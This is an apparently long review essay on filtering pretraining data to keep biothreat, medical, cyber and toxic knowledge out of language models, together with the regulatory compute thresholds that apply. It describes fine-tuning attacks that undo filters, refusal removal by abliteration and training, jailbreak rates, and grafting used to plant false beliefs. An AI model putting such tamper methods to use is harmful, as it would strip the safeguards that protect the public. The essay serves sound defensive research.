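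To measure tamper resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss on other PubMed text. They also tested token filtering, and tried RMU, an unlearning method, on a model that they had already filtered. RMU pushes a model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction. These are the results in millions of tokens:

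| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, the attack needed about 20 times as many tokens against DETER as against filtering alone. DETER reduced general ability only slightly, and at that size it harmed biology performance only a little more than filtering did. On medical questions, DETER kept an advantage over document filtering to the end of the attack, but its advantage over token filtering had disappeared by then. The 20-fold figure is therefore a fair measure of how much DETER slowed the recovery of medical prose, but it probably overstates how much DETER slowed the recovery of medical knowledge.

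Glarou and Jaggi caution that even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining text, and that every method failed within the budget they tested. They also pretrained each model only once. But DETER's resistance rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, while RMU's did not rise, so suppression is worth testing at the size of the Deep Ignorance models.

### Why did filtering look so much weaker than in Deep Ignorance?

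The filtered Deep Ignorance models had not caught up with their baseline after training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. In the DETER experiment, a filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, less than a third of one batch of its pretraining. The two studies tested roughly the same safeguard, but these token counts differ by a factor of at least 3,000.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the two teams measured. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, which require particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi used loss on PubMed text, which a model can lower by learning how medical papers are worded and laid out. Their unfiltered baseline had trained on educational web pages, with no extra training on PubMed, so a filtered model could match its loss partly by learning the style of journal articles and might still have learned much less medicine. They had a good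 reason to use loss, since models this small can score near chance on exams whatever their training.

The unfiltered baselines also differ greatly. A Deep Ignorance model has nearly seven times as many parameters as the largest DETER model and trained on about 27 times as much text, so its unfiltered version presumably had more specialist knowledge for an attacker to restore. Measuring fine-tuning as a share of pretraining tokens shrinks the gap between the studies from 3,000-fold to about 110-fold. This adjustment is rough, because nobody has shown that the fine-tuning an attack needs grows in proportion to pretraining.

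Medicine is also a much broader subject than biothreats. Glarou and Jaggi deliberately kept text on public health, psychology, pregnancy and general biology, which shares vocabulary with medical papers, so a filtered model would already have learned most of the relevant words before fine-tuning.

Their filter may also have let more through. F1, a common score for classifiers, combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Their document classifier scored 0.78, while the one Rathi and Radford trained scored 0.94, though on different test documents. I doubt this explains much.

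At the 5% cut-off, the classifier had a precision of 94% and a recall of 51%, which implies that medical documents made up roughly 9% of the collection. Removing the top 20% should have caught most of them.

The results from Rathi and Radford also suggest that the filter is not the main cause. They used the better classifier and the same kind of loss test, but at 1.8 billion parameters, their document-filtered model still needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as a model with RMU. In *Deep Ignorance*, the effect of filtering lasted more than ten times as long as that of safeguards applied after pretraining. Low durability on text loss therefore seems common in small models with document filters, rather than peculiar to DETER.

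Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Rathi and Radford found token removal nearly nine times as durable as document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi found it only about twice as durable. The results also conflict on the effect of model size. As models grew, document filtering took slightly fewer tokens to undo in the DETER models but became harder to undo in the protein models. One possible reason is that the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, while the larger DETER models trained on more.

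The most useful next experiment would measure both text loss and exam accuracy on the same models. The Deep Ignorance checkpoints are public, so another group could fine-tune the filtered model and its baseline while tracking both measures. If the loss recovered within a million tokens and the exam score did not, the choice of measure would account for most of the gap.

### Reusing the Deep Ignorance models

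Other researchers have used these checkpoints for purposes their makers did not pursue. *Bergson* (2026) introduces an open-source library for data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training text contributed to a model's abilities. One case study required a model with little knowledge of biothreats that could still learn, so the researchers used the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model. They trained it on 130 million tokens, mostly proxy papers with some of the published annealing data, and scored each token by its influence on the robust WMDP-Bio questions.

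They then repeated the training without the most influential 10% of tokens. The loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they left out a random 10%. The classifiers in the other studies instead look for text about a subject, which may not be the text that teaches a model most about it. Rathi and Radford suggested filtering by influence for this reason. In the case study, attribution found influential tokens during a short fine-tuning run, but applying it to hundreds of billions of pretraining tokens would take much more compute.

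*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* also used the strongly filtered model and the baseline to argue that the absence of knowledge doesn't by itself guarantee resistance to retraining.

Both projects depended on the release of the filtered weights, so neither had to pretrain a model of this size. The attribution study also used the published data.

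### Toxic text

Experiments on toxic and otherwise harmful text seem to point the other way. For Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, filtering alone made matters worse. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters using the public recipe and data of Hugging Face's SmolLM2, after scoring the text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Every model then received the same instruction and refusal training, followed by some practice on school mathematics problems, which tends to wear refusals away. The team measured how often each model went along with harmful requests:

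| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues explain the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% by saying that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but chance could also produce a rise this small. If jailbreak rates vary between runs as much as Chang and colleagues found, the difference between two single models would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the fall to 20.0%.

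The team released its classifier, its new datasets and a model for each stage of the recipe. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) could therefore compare filtering alone with the full recipe without pretraining any models themselves. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, they found that refusals held up better under tampering in the model trained with the full recipe.

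In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to their training data. They trained one-billion-parameter models with OLMo's architecture on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, mixed with posts from the internet forum 4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25% in steps of five points, while the amount of clean text stayed the same. They chose OLMo because it is open from data cleaning to evaluation, though they supplied their own data and trained from scratch. They trained each version twice with different seeds, and each run took at most 12 hours on 16 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, all 12 runs would cost less than $5,000.

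Their reasoning starts from the limited space inside a model. A model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

where each v is a direction of length one, so that 0 means no overlap with any other concept and 1 means complete overlap with at least one. In a tiny test network, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. If the same is true of toxicity, a model that has seen more of it should have a more distinct direction for it, and a developer can push the model away from that direction with less damage to everything else.

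The results fit this account. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model trained on clean text scored 41.4 and the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5. Weak steering away from the toxic direction lowered the scores to 36.3 and 16.3 respectively, with almost the same loss on ordinary text. Two common kinds of post-training also worked better on the 10% model, though one of them only slightly. Above 10% 4chan text, the benefit from steering shrank.

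These findings don't contradict the biology experiments if, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities such as rudeness. They do raise a reasonable worry that filtering out all knowledge of a subject could leave a model unable to refuse questions about it.

Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine by training their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the baseline, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. They think the filtered model only had to tell unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic in context. Consistent with this, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing two branches of medicine, so a developer could not easily set different rules for each.

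The document-filtered model did badly on the same test and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. *Deep Ignorance* used document filters and never trained its models as assistants, so nobody knows whether those models could learn to refuse biothreat questions without also refusing harmless ones.

Filtering can also improve a model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that, with the same token budget as *Deep Ignorance*, a model showed less misaligned behaviour when a blocklist was used to remove text about AI systems from its training data. Adding examples of AI systems behaving well helped far more than filtering did, much as adding refusals and moral education had in the work by Maini and colleagues. This approach has no obvious equivalent for biothreat knowledge, because examples of good behaviour can't make a model forget a fact. O'Brien and colleagues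 tried adding false biology, but it mostly failed to help.

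## Can the question be answered without a fully open stack?

Studying data filtering does not require a fully open stack, although most of the experiments described so far used public text. Someone has to control the data and the training run, and a company controls both for its own models without publishing anything. A company's private experiment can therefore answer the question, but outsiders have to take much of the answer on trust. Outsiders can also download a finished open-weight model and try to imitate the effect of a filter, but these imitations mostly answer other questions.

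### Anthropic's private experiment

In August 2025, the month *Deep Ignorance* first appeared, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described an experiment in removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from Anthropic's own data. The team scored every document with a classifier, discarded those above a threshold, and trained models from scratch on the rest. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that each filtered model and its matched baseline trained on the same number of documents.

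The team compared six kinds of classifier, from a simple search for listed names to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had no labelled documents for testing, so they generated some with Sonnet, using its answers to WMDP questions as harmful examples and its answers to ordinary science questions from MMLU as harmless ones. Sonnet performed best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but running it on the whole collection would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

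The ranking did not hold in the pretraining runs. When the team added Sonnet's judgement as a second step, models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the ones Sonnet wrote. The result is a good reason to be wary of any filter tested only on labelled documents.

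With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That looks like a drop of about 9%, but Chen and colleagues report a cut of 33%. They first subtract the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

relative reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%.

By the same calculation, the Deep Ignorance filters removed 42% and 50% of the baseline's lead over chance on the robust multiple-choice questions. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's filter covered other weapons as well as biological ones, and the models and questions differed.

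The 33% figure is also fairly uncertain. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points. If these margins are standard errors, the relative cut has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. The team also chose the threshold after seeing results at several, which tends to exaggerate the effect. And the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so it had little knowledge to lose.

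Filtering did not significantly harm performance on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose or code. Mathematics results were noisier, improving at some filtering thresholds and worsening at others.

This was a proper filtering experiment, and it needed no public data, code or checkpoints. But outsiders can check very little of it. Chen and colleagues give the size of their models only as "medium" and don't report how much text the filter removed. Nobody outside Anthropic has the training data, the discarded documents or the weights of either model, so outsiders can't check whether the filter discarded harmless documents, or test the models without showing them the answer choices. The team left resistance to fine-tuning for future work, which only Anthropic could do on these models.

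In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, wrote that the company had looked into filtering out information about chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. Wei reported that removing only very specific information had a fairly small effect on what the models could do, while broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought going further would probably remove so much chemistry and biology that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected learned knowledge to matter less as models did more of their own research with tools.

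Wei may well be right, since Anthropic can test stronger models than any academic group can train. But O'Brien replied with questions that the statement had not answered. He asked how elaborate the filters were, whether the company had replaced the discarded documents with harmless biology, and whether the tests resembled exams or real tasks. He also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

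The encouraging 2025 post and the discouraging 2026 conclusion could both be correct. A filter that removes a third of a weak model's small advantage over random guessing might be far from adequate for a strong model. The company has the data that would settle this.

### The negative result attributed to OpenAI

Soon after Anthropic's post appeared, O'Brien said that its findings and his own were hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. He didn't name a document, but the most likely candidate is one about gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released that August.

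OpenAI has published little about how it filtered the training data for its gpt-oss models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company removed certain harmful CBRN data during pretraining. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI reused the filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes those filters in roughly a sentence, which says that the company used its moderation tool and safety classifiers.

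Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of filtering by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about equally well on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, so the researchers expected it to be better at biology. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, as they had done with gpt-oss, so that refusals wouldn't distort the scores. The two models then did about equally well on the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had not produced easy gains, and that attackers might not benefit much from training gpt-oss on more biology.

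The result is weak evidence about filtering. The two models are not a matched pair, and OpenAI hasn't published how they differ in size, data or training. Such a difference could have hidden an effect of the missing biology data. The comparison also concerned the halved datasets, and OpenAI doesn't say whether o4-mini's data had gone through the GPT-4o filters too. If it had, the comparison provides no evidence about those filters.

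Halving a dataset is also a much milder treatment than filtering it. Suppose that OpenAI dropped half of the documents at random. A fact that appears in n of them disappears completely with probability

(1/2)ⁿ,

which for ten documents is about one in a thousand. The model would see most facts less often, but it would still see them. A filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* tries to remove all ten documents.

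OpenAI has documented a null result from halving some of its biology data, but without a matched baseline. A negative result for filtering itself, with a matched baseline, can't be traced to any published OpenAI document, though the company may have run such an experiment privately.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Beam

Two open-weight developers made claims about filtering in late 2026, and neither claim turns out to concern biology.

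Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that O'Brien had mentioned, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot had removed data related to cybersecurity. The story mentions no filtering of biology data, so the model provides no evidence about biothreats.

Moonshot made an unusually direct comparison. On its internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro succeeded 81.0% of the time, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without the precautions. Guessing doesn't help on this test, so there is no chance score to subtract, and the relative reduction is 9.5 ÷ 90.5, or about 10%. K3.1 Pro failed twice as often as the version without the precautions, but it still did better than its predecessor.

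Moonshot did the filtering after the main pretraining run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the announcement's section on hacking and reports that Moonshot removed the data from midtraining and from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kimi K3 had probably learned plenty about software security by then. Outsiders can't find out how much, because NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K3 through its service, lists the pretraining datasets as undisclosed.

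Moonshot promised to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November. Outsiders could use them to measure how well the model hacks, but they would also need the unfiltered version and the test to check the ten-point difference.

Reflection AI, an American company, includes pretraining data filtering among the safety measures for Beam, its first open-weight model. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company removed duplicates, personal information and "not safe for work" content, which mostly means sexual material, and left filters for individual harms to future models. Someone who read only the summary could easily think that the company had filtered out weapons-related biology.

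Beam's test results fit the longer description. Beam got 61% right on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. That was the highest score of the 13 models Reflection AI tested, though the top five scored within a point of one another. Biologists answering questions in their own fields had a median score below 31%.

One of the other 12 models was gpt-oss-120b, whose pretraining data OpenAI had filtered for hazardous biological knowledge. All 13 models scored at least 48.3%, so gpt-oss still did far better than the typical expert. The filter didn't leave it ignorant of the subject but may still have lowered its score, and measuring by how much would require an unfiltered gpt-oss.

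### Starting from open weights

An outsider who has only the weights can learn a lot about what a model can do, including what it could do if someone misused it. Wallace and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss before its release by simulating a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained the model to comply with every request, search the web and answer expert biology questions. The resulting model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one biology test and lower on the others.

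OpenAI used its private training tools to attack gpt-oss, but an outsider with enough money could attempt something similar with the published weights. Such a test may be more useful than a filtering experiment for deciding whether a release is dangerous. It can't show how much the filter contributed, because there is no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to attack in the same way.

Researchers have several ways to imitate the missing half of the experiment:

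| Method | What the researchers do | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Train a finished model to do badly on the subject | How well knowledge can be hidden |
| Continued training | Train a finished model further on text without the subject | How much a model forgets |
| Distillation | Train a new model to copy an unlearned one | Whether hidden knowledge carries over to a copy |
| Grafting | Train an early checkpoint, then add the change to a later one | How a change before post-training affects the assistant |

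**Unlearning** takes the fewest resources of these substitutes. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, an unlearning method, was about as good as filtering against changes to the prompt but far weaker against further training. Resistance to further training is the most important question about open-weight models, and a researcher who used unlearning as a stand-in for filtering would have wrongly concluded that filtering lacks it too.

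In **continued training on filtered text**, the researcher trains a finished model on a large body of text with the subject removed, hoping that new learning will overwrite the old. But training changes the weights only as far as this helps to predict the text at hand, so training on text without virology does not directly erase what the model knows about virology. The model will forget some of it incidentally as it reuses the same weights for other things. The result therefore measures how much old knowledge survives further training, whereas a model trained from the start on filtered text never had that knowledge.

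Such training can even backfire, as it did in *Deep Ignorance* when harmless Wikipedia articles revived suppressed knowledge. Longer training might eventually remove the knowledge, but at some point it would amount to nearly a new pretraining run. A better design would start from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned much biology, but an open-weight release may not include intermediate checkpoints.

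**Distillation** trains a new model, the student, to copy the predictions of an existing one, the teacher. In ordinary pretraining the student would learn only which token actually came next. Here it learns the teacher's whole list of probabilities. A common form of the quantity to minimise, averaged over all positions in the text, is

L = Σ p_teacher(t) × log [p_teacher(t) ÷ p_student(t)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token t. It reaches zero when the two models agree exactly. In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one as a way to make unlearning harder to reverse. A student that starts from random weights copies only the teacher's behaviour, so any knowledge still hidden in the teacher's weights should stay behind.

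This is probably the closest of the four to filtering, because the student is never trained on the dangerous documents. But the student could still learn some of the dangerous knowledge from the teacher's probabilities, which may retain traces of it, depending on how thoroughly it was suppressed in the teacher. The experiment therefore tests an unlearning method. It can't show whether a particular blocklist would have caught the right documents, which a developer about to start pretraining wants to know.

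Distillation doesn't necessarily save compute, either. For a teacher and student with P parameters each and D tokens of text, running the teacher takes about 2PD FLOP and training the student about 6PD. The total of 8PD is a third more than pretraining on the same text. Distillation takes less compute than pretraining only if the student is smaller or can learn from fewer tokens. It also still needs a large collection of text for the teacher to make predictions on.

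**Grafting** solves a different practical problem. A change to the pretraining data affects the finished assistant, but to measure this properly a researcher would have to repeat all of the post-training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, avoid the repetition. They train the base model (the checkpoint from before post-training) on some new documents, record how the weights changed, and add that change to the finished assistant:

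θ_grafted = θ_post + Δ, where Δ = θ_base after the new documents − θ_base.

Here θ_base and θ_post are the weights before and after post-training. The method assumes that the effects of the documents and of post-training can be added together.

Nutter and colleagues used grafting to plant beliefs in versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, by training on invented documents about fictional companies. Grafting planted the beliefs about as well as training the assistant directly, and did less damage to its ability to tell real companies from fictional ones. The directly trained model assigned a 53% chance that Tyrell Corporation, a science fiction company, was real, compared with 18% for the grafted model and 3% for the original.

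Removing knowledge is harder. For a filter, Δ would have to represent the effect of excluding certain documents from all of pretraining. Measuring that takes one filtered and one unfiltered pretraining run, which is the computation the shortcut was meant to avoid. Even then, two models trained separately for hundreds of billions of tokens may organise their knowledge so differently that the difference between their weights means little. A researcher could instead add an unlearning update, but that would bring back the weaknesses of unlearning.

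Grafting might be more useful for the annealing stage, which is much shorter. A researcher could anneal the same checkpoint on filtered and unfiltered text, then add each resulting change to a finished assistant to see whether the difference remains. This experiment would take little compute on Olmo 3. But validating grafting still required an open stack. Nutter and colleagues used Olmo 3's full series of checkpoints to find out at which stage grafting works, and they also midtrained and post-trained a model in full to check that grafting gave similar results.

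### Public data and a private training run

The protein experiments in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* fall between the two extremes, because the source data are public but the team withheld the trained models. Anyone who wants to check the results has to repeat the pretraining.

Training one model with 3 billion parameters on 315 billion tokens takes about 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the usual approximation. At the chip speed and hourly price that the researchers assume, this is roughly 4,700 chip-hours and $19,000, or $38,000 for a filtered model and its baseline. The fine-tuning that undid the filter at this size cost them between $47 and $79. Someone with the weights could check that finding for about the same amount, instead of first spending hundreds of times as much to train the models.

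The cost of pretraining also discourages smaller questions. In one of the largest filtered models, a single viral family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 77% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. A virologist might ask whether this pattern holds on other tests or is specific to one training run. With the model's weights, the virologist could answer the first question in an afternoon. Using the public data, a group could in principle answer both, but only if it could afford to pretrain a model.

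The team has a reasonable case for caution, because a fine-tuned protein model might help someone design a dangerous virus. The arrangement also lets outsiders check more than Anthropic's does. They can inspect the source data, apply the same rules to it and see which proteins are removed, without training a model.

### Which claims depend on openness?

How much openness an experiment needs depends on what its authors claim, and on whether anyone else has to be able to check it:

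| Claim | What the experimenters need | What others need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter reduced a model's knowledge | Control of the data and training run, public or private | Weights of the filtered model and its baseline |
| The filter removed the right documents and spared the others | The training collection and the filter | The same, or a large sample of the discarded documents |
| The filtered model resists further training | Weights of both models | Weights of both models |
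| A released model knows little about biothreats | Its weights | Its weights |
| The result holds for other filters, data and random seeds | Data and code for new training runs | Public data and code |

Only the last row comes close to justifying the word "prerequisite", and even there a company could do the work in private. People outside the companies would need public data and code to do it. This narrower claim matters because most of what anyone can now check about filtering comes from outsiders. The studies of single tokens, suppression during pretraining and mixing in toxic text all started from public collections.

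If Anthropic had published only its two "medium" models, other researchers could have confirmed the drop in accuracy and measured tamper resistance within days. They couldn't have judged whether the filter discarded useful biology, and they would have had to trust Anthropic's claim that the models differed only in their training data. With a fully open stack, anyone with enough money can check that claim by repeating the run.

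Private control has one clear advantage, which is scale. Only the largest companies can afford to train matched pairs of frontier models, so evidence on whether filtering still works at that scale will almost certainly come from closed stacks, if it comes at all. Wei's statement suggests that Anthropic already has some. Until a company publishes its methods and measurements, outsiders can't check its conclusions about large models and can verify only small experiments.

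## Would rules aimed at frontier model weights reach these research models?

Rules aimed at frontier models would mostly not cover the models in these experiments. The main rules apply only above a compute threshold, and the Deep Ignorance models fall below every threshold in force in December 2026. The Olmo 3 models are probably the best base for the next filtering experiments. They exceed the lowest threshold, which the European Union sets for general-purpose models, but are far below the others. None of these laws bans publishing weights as such, though some American proposals could go further.

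The table uses the reported figure for Deep Ignorance, which includes some repeated computation. The other rows use the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D. The last row is a hypothetical model about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B.

| Model | Training FLOP | Above 10²³ (EU, general-purpose)? | Above 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk)? | Above 10²⁶ (California and New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 2.2 × 10²² | No | No | No |
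| Deep Ignorance, 6.9B | 3.14 × 10²² | No | No | No |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.5 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| 70B model, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |

A Deep Ignorance model would need about three times as much compute to reach the lower European threshold, and about 3,200 times as much to reach the American one.

### The European Union

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities, and the 10²³ FLOP threshold in the European Commission's guidelines is only a rough indicator of them. According to the law firm Freshfields, a model above the threshold isn't general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, and a model below it may be general-purpose if it can do many different things well. The Deep Ignorance models could therefore count in principle, but this seems unlikely because they repeat themselves and don't follow instructions.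 The guidelines are also non-binding, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations*.

According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's working paper proposed a lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, which Pythia 12B and every Deep Ignorance model would have exceeded. The Commission raised the threshold tenfold in the final version.

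Both sizes of Olmo 3 exceed the threshold, but Ai2 might still argue that they fall under the Act's exemption for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A filtered model and its baseline, published so that others can compare them, would have a good claim to this exemption. Olmo's claim is weaker because its licence allows commercial use.

The duties also begin only when a developer places a model on the European market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". A free download can qualify, but a non-profit laboratory could argue that its release isn't a commercial activity. No court appears to have settled the point.

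If Olmo 3 does count, the Act's open-source exemption would free Ai2 from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and from appointing a representative in the EU. Ai2 would still need a policy for complying with European copyright law, including website owners' requests not to mine their text. It would also have to publish a summary of the training content, for which the Commission released a template in July 2025.

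The summary should be easy to write for a developer that has already published its training text. The copyright policy could take more work because about three-quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining text comes from web pages.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, as DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes. The Commission's power to fine developers under the Act started a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gives older models such as OLMo 2 until August 2027 to comply, but Olmo 3 came out in November 2025, so it doesn't get the extra time.

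Researchers who start from somebody else's Olmo checkpoint would usually have no obligations. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Under the guidelines, a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Olmo 3 7B, a third is about 8 × 10²² FLOP. Repeating its midtraining on 100 billion filtered tokens would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a twentieth of that. A group that pretrained a filtered Olmo 3 7B from scratch would be the provider of a new model, and all 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP would count as that model's training compute.

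The heavier European duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the European Commission says includes loss of control over the model. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about nine times the compute used for Olmo 3 32B, but developers can contest the presumption. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. The open-source exemption does not apply to models classified as posing systemic risk.

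### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Olmo and Pythia fit that description, and Deep Ignorance arguably does too. Only the compute threshold keeps them from being "frontier models", which must be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

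Any developer above the compute line is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but those with more revenue have more duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, including facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its assessments of that risk. Only developers above this revenue threshold face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

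A non-profit that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have to file the short report. At Olmo 3 32B's cost per FLOP, such a run would cost around $250 million, so the requirement is not a practical concern for the laboratories discussed here.

SB 53 allows developers to publish frontier weights. It counts making a model available for others to use, modify or copy as deployment, which requires a transparency report. Large developers must also publish a plan that covers the security of model weights, but only for unreleased models. Giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, which could help a company that wanted outsiders to test a filtered model and its baseline in private.

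The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making a biological weapon, but excludes the risk from information that is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion would seem to cover facts that a model learned from published papers, but it might not cover help with turning those facts into a working procedure.

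New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). It also covered some models distilled from frontier ones, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amendment replaced these tests with California's definitions.

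*An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Assembly's version of the amendment, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California has no equivalent exemption. EleutherAI and Ai2 are not universities, so New York's exemption wouldn't cover them if the compute threshold fell.

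### Federal rules that have lapsed

The United States has no federal statute like these, but two earlier federal rules used compute thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

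The 10²³ FLOP threshold was the only one of these designed with biology in mind, but it would have missed nearly all the filtering research. Deep Ignorance used less compute than that and trained on ordinary text. The largest protein language models in the Oxford filtering study used about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly an eighteenth of the threshold. Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers left certain viruses out of its training data, came out a month after the order was revoked, but it would have been well over the threshold. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, which took around 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

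The Biden administration's last export rule, issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights. In May 2025, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### The federal government in 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models. The order sets a voluntary review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). It also rules out mandatory licensing before release, as Mills reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

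The administration kept the framework for these reviews private. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this and that some critics feared the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Without the text, outsiders couldn't check which models it treated as frontier. The framework is voluntary, so EleutherAI and Ai2 don't have to take part, but a later law could adopt its definitions and require them to.

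Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed it could restrict a model without any threshold. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two named models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

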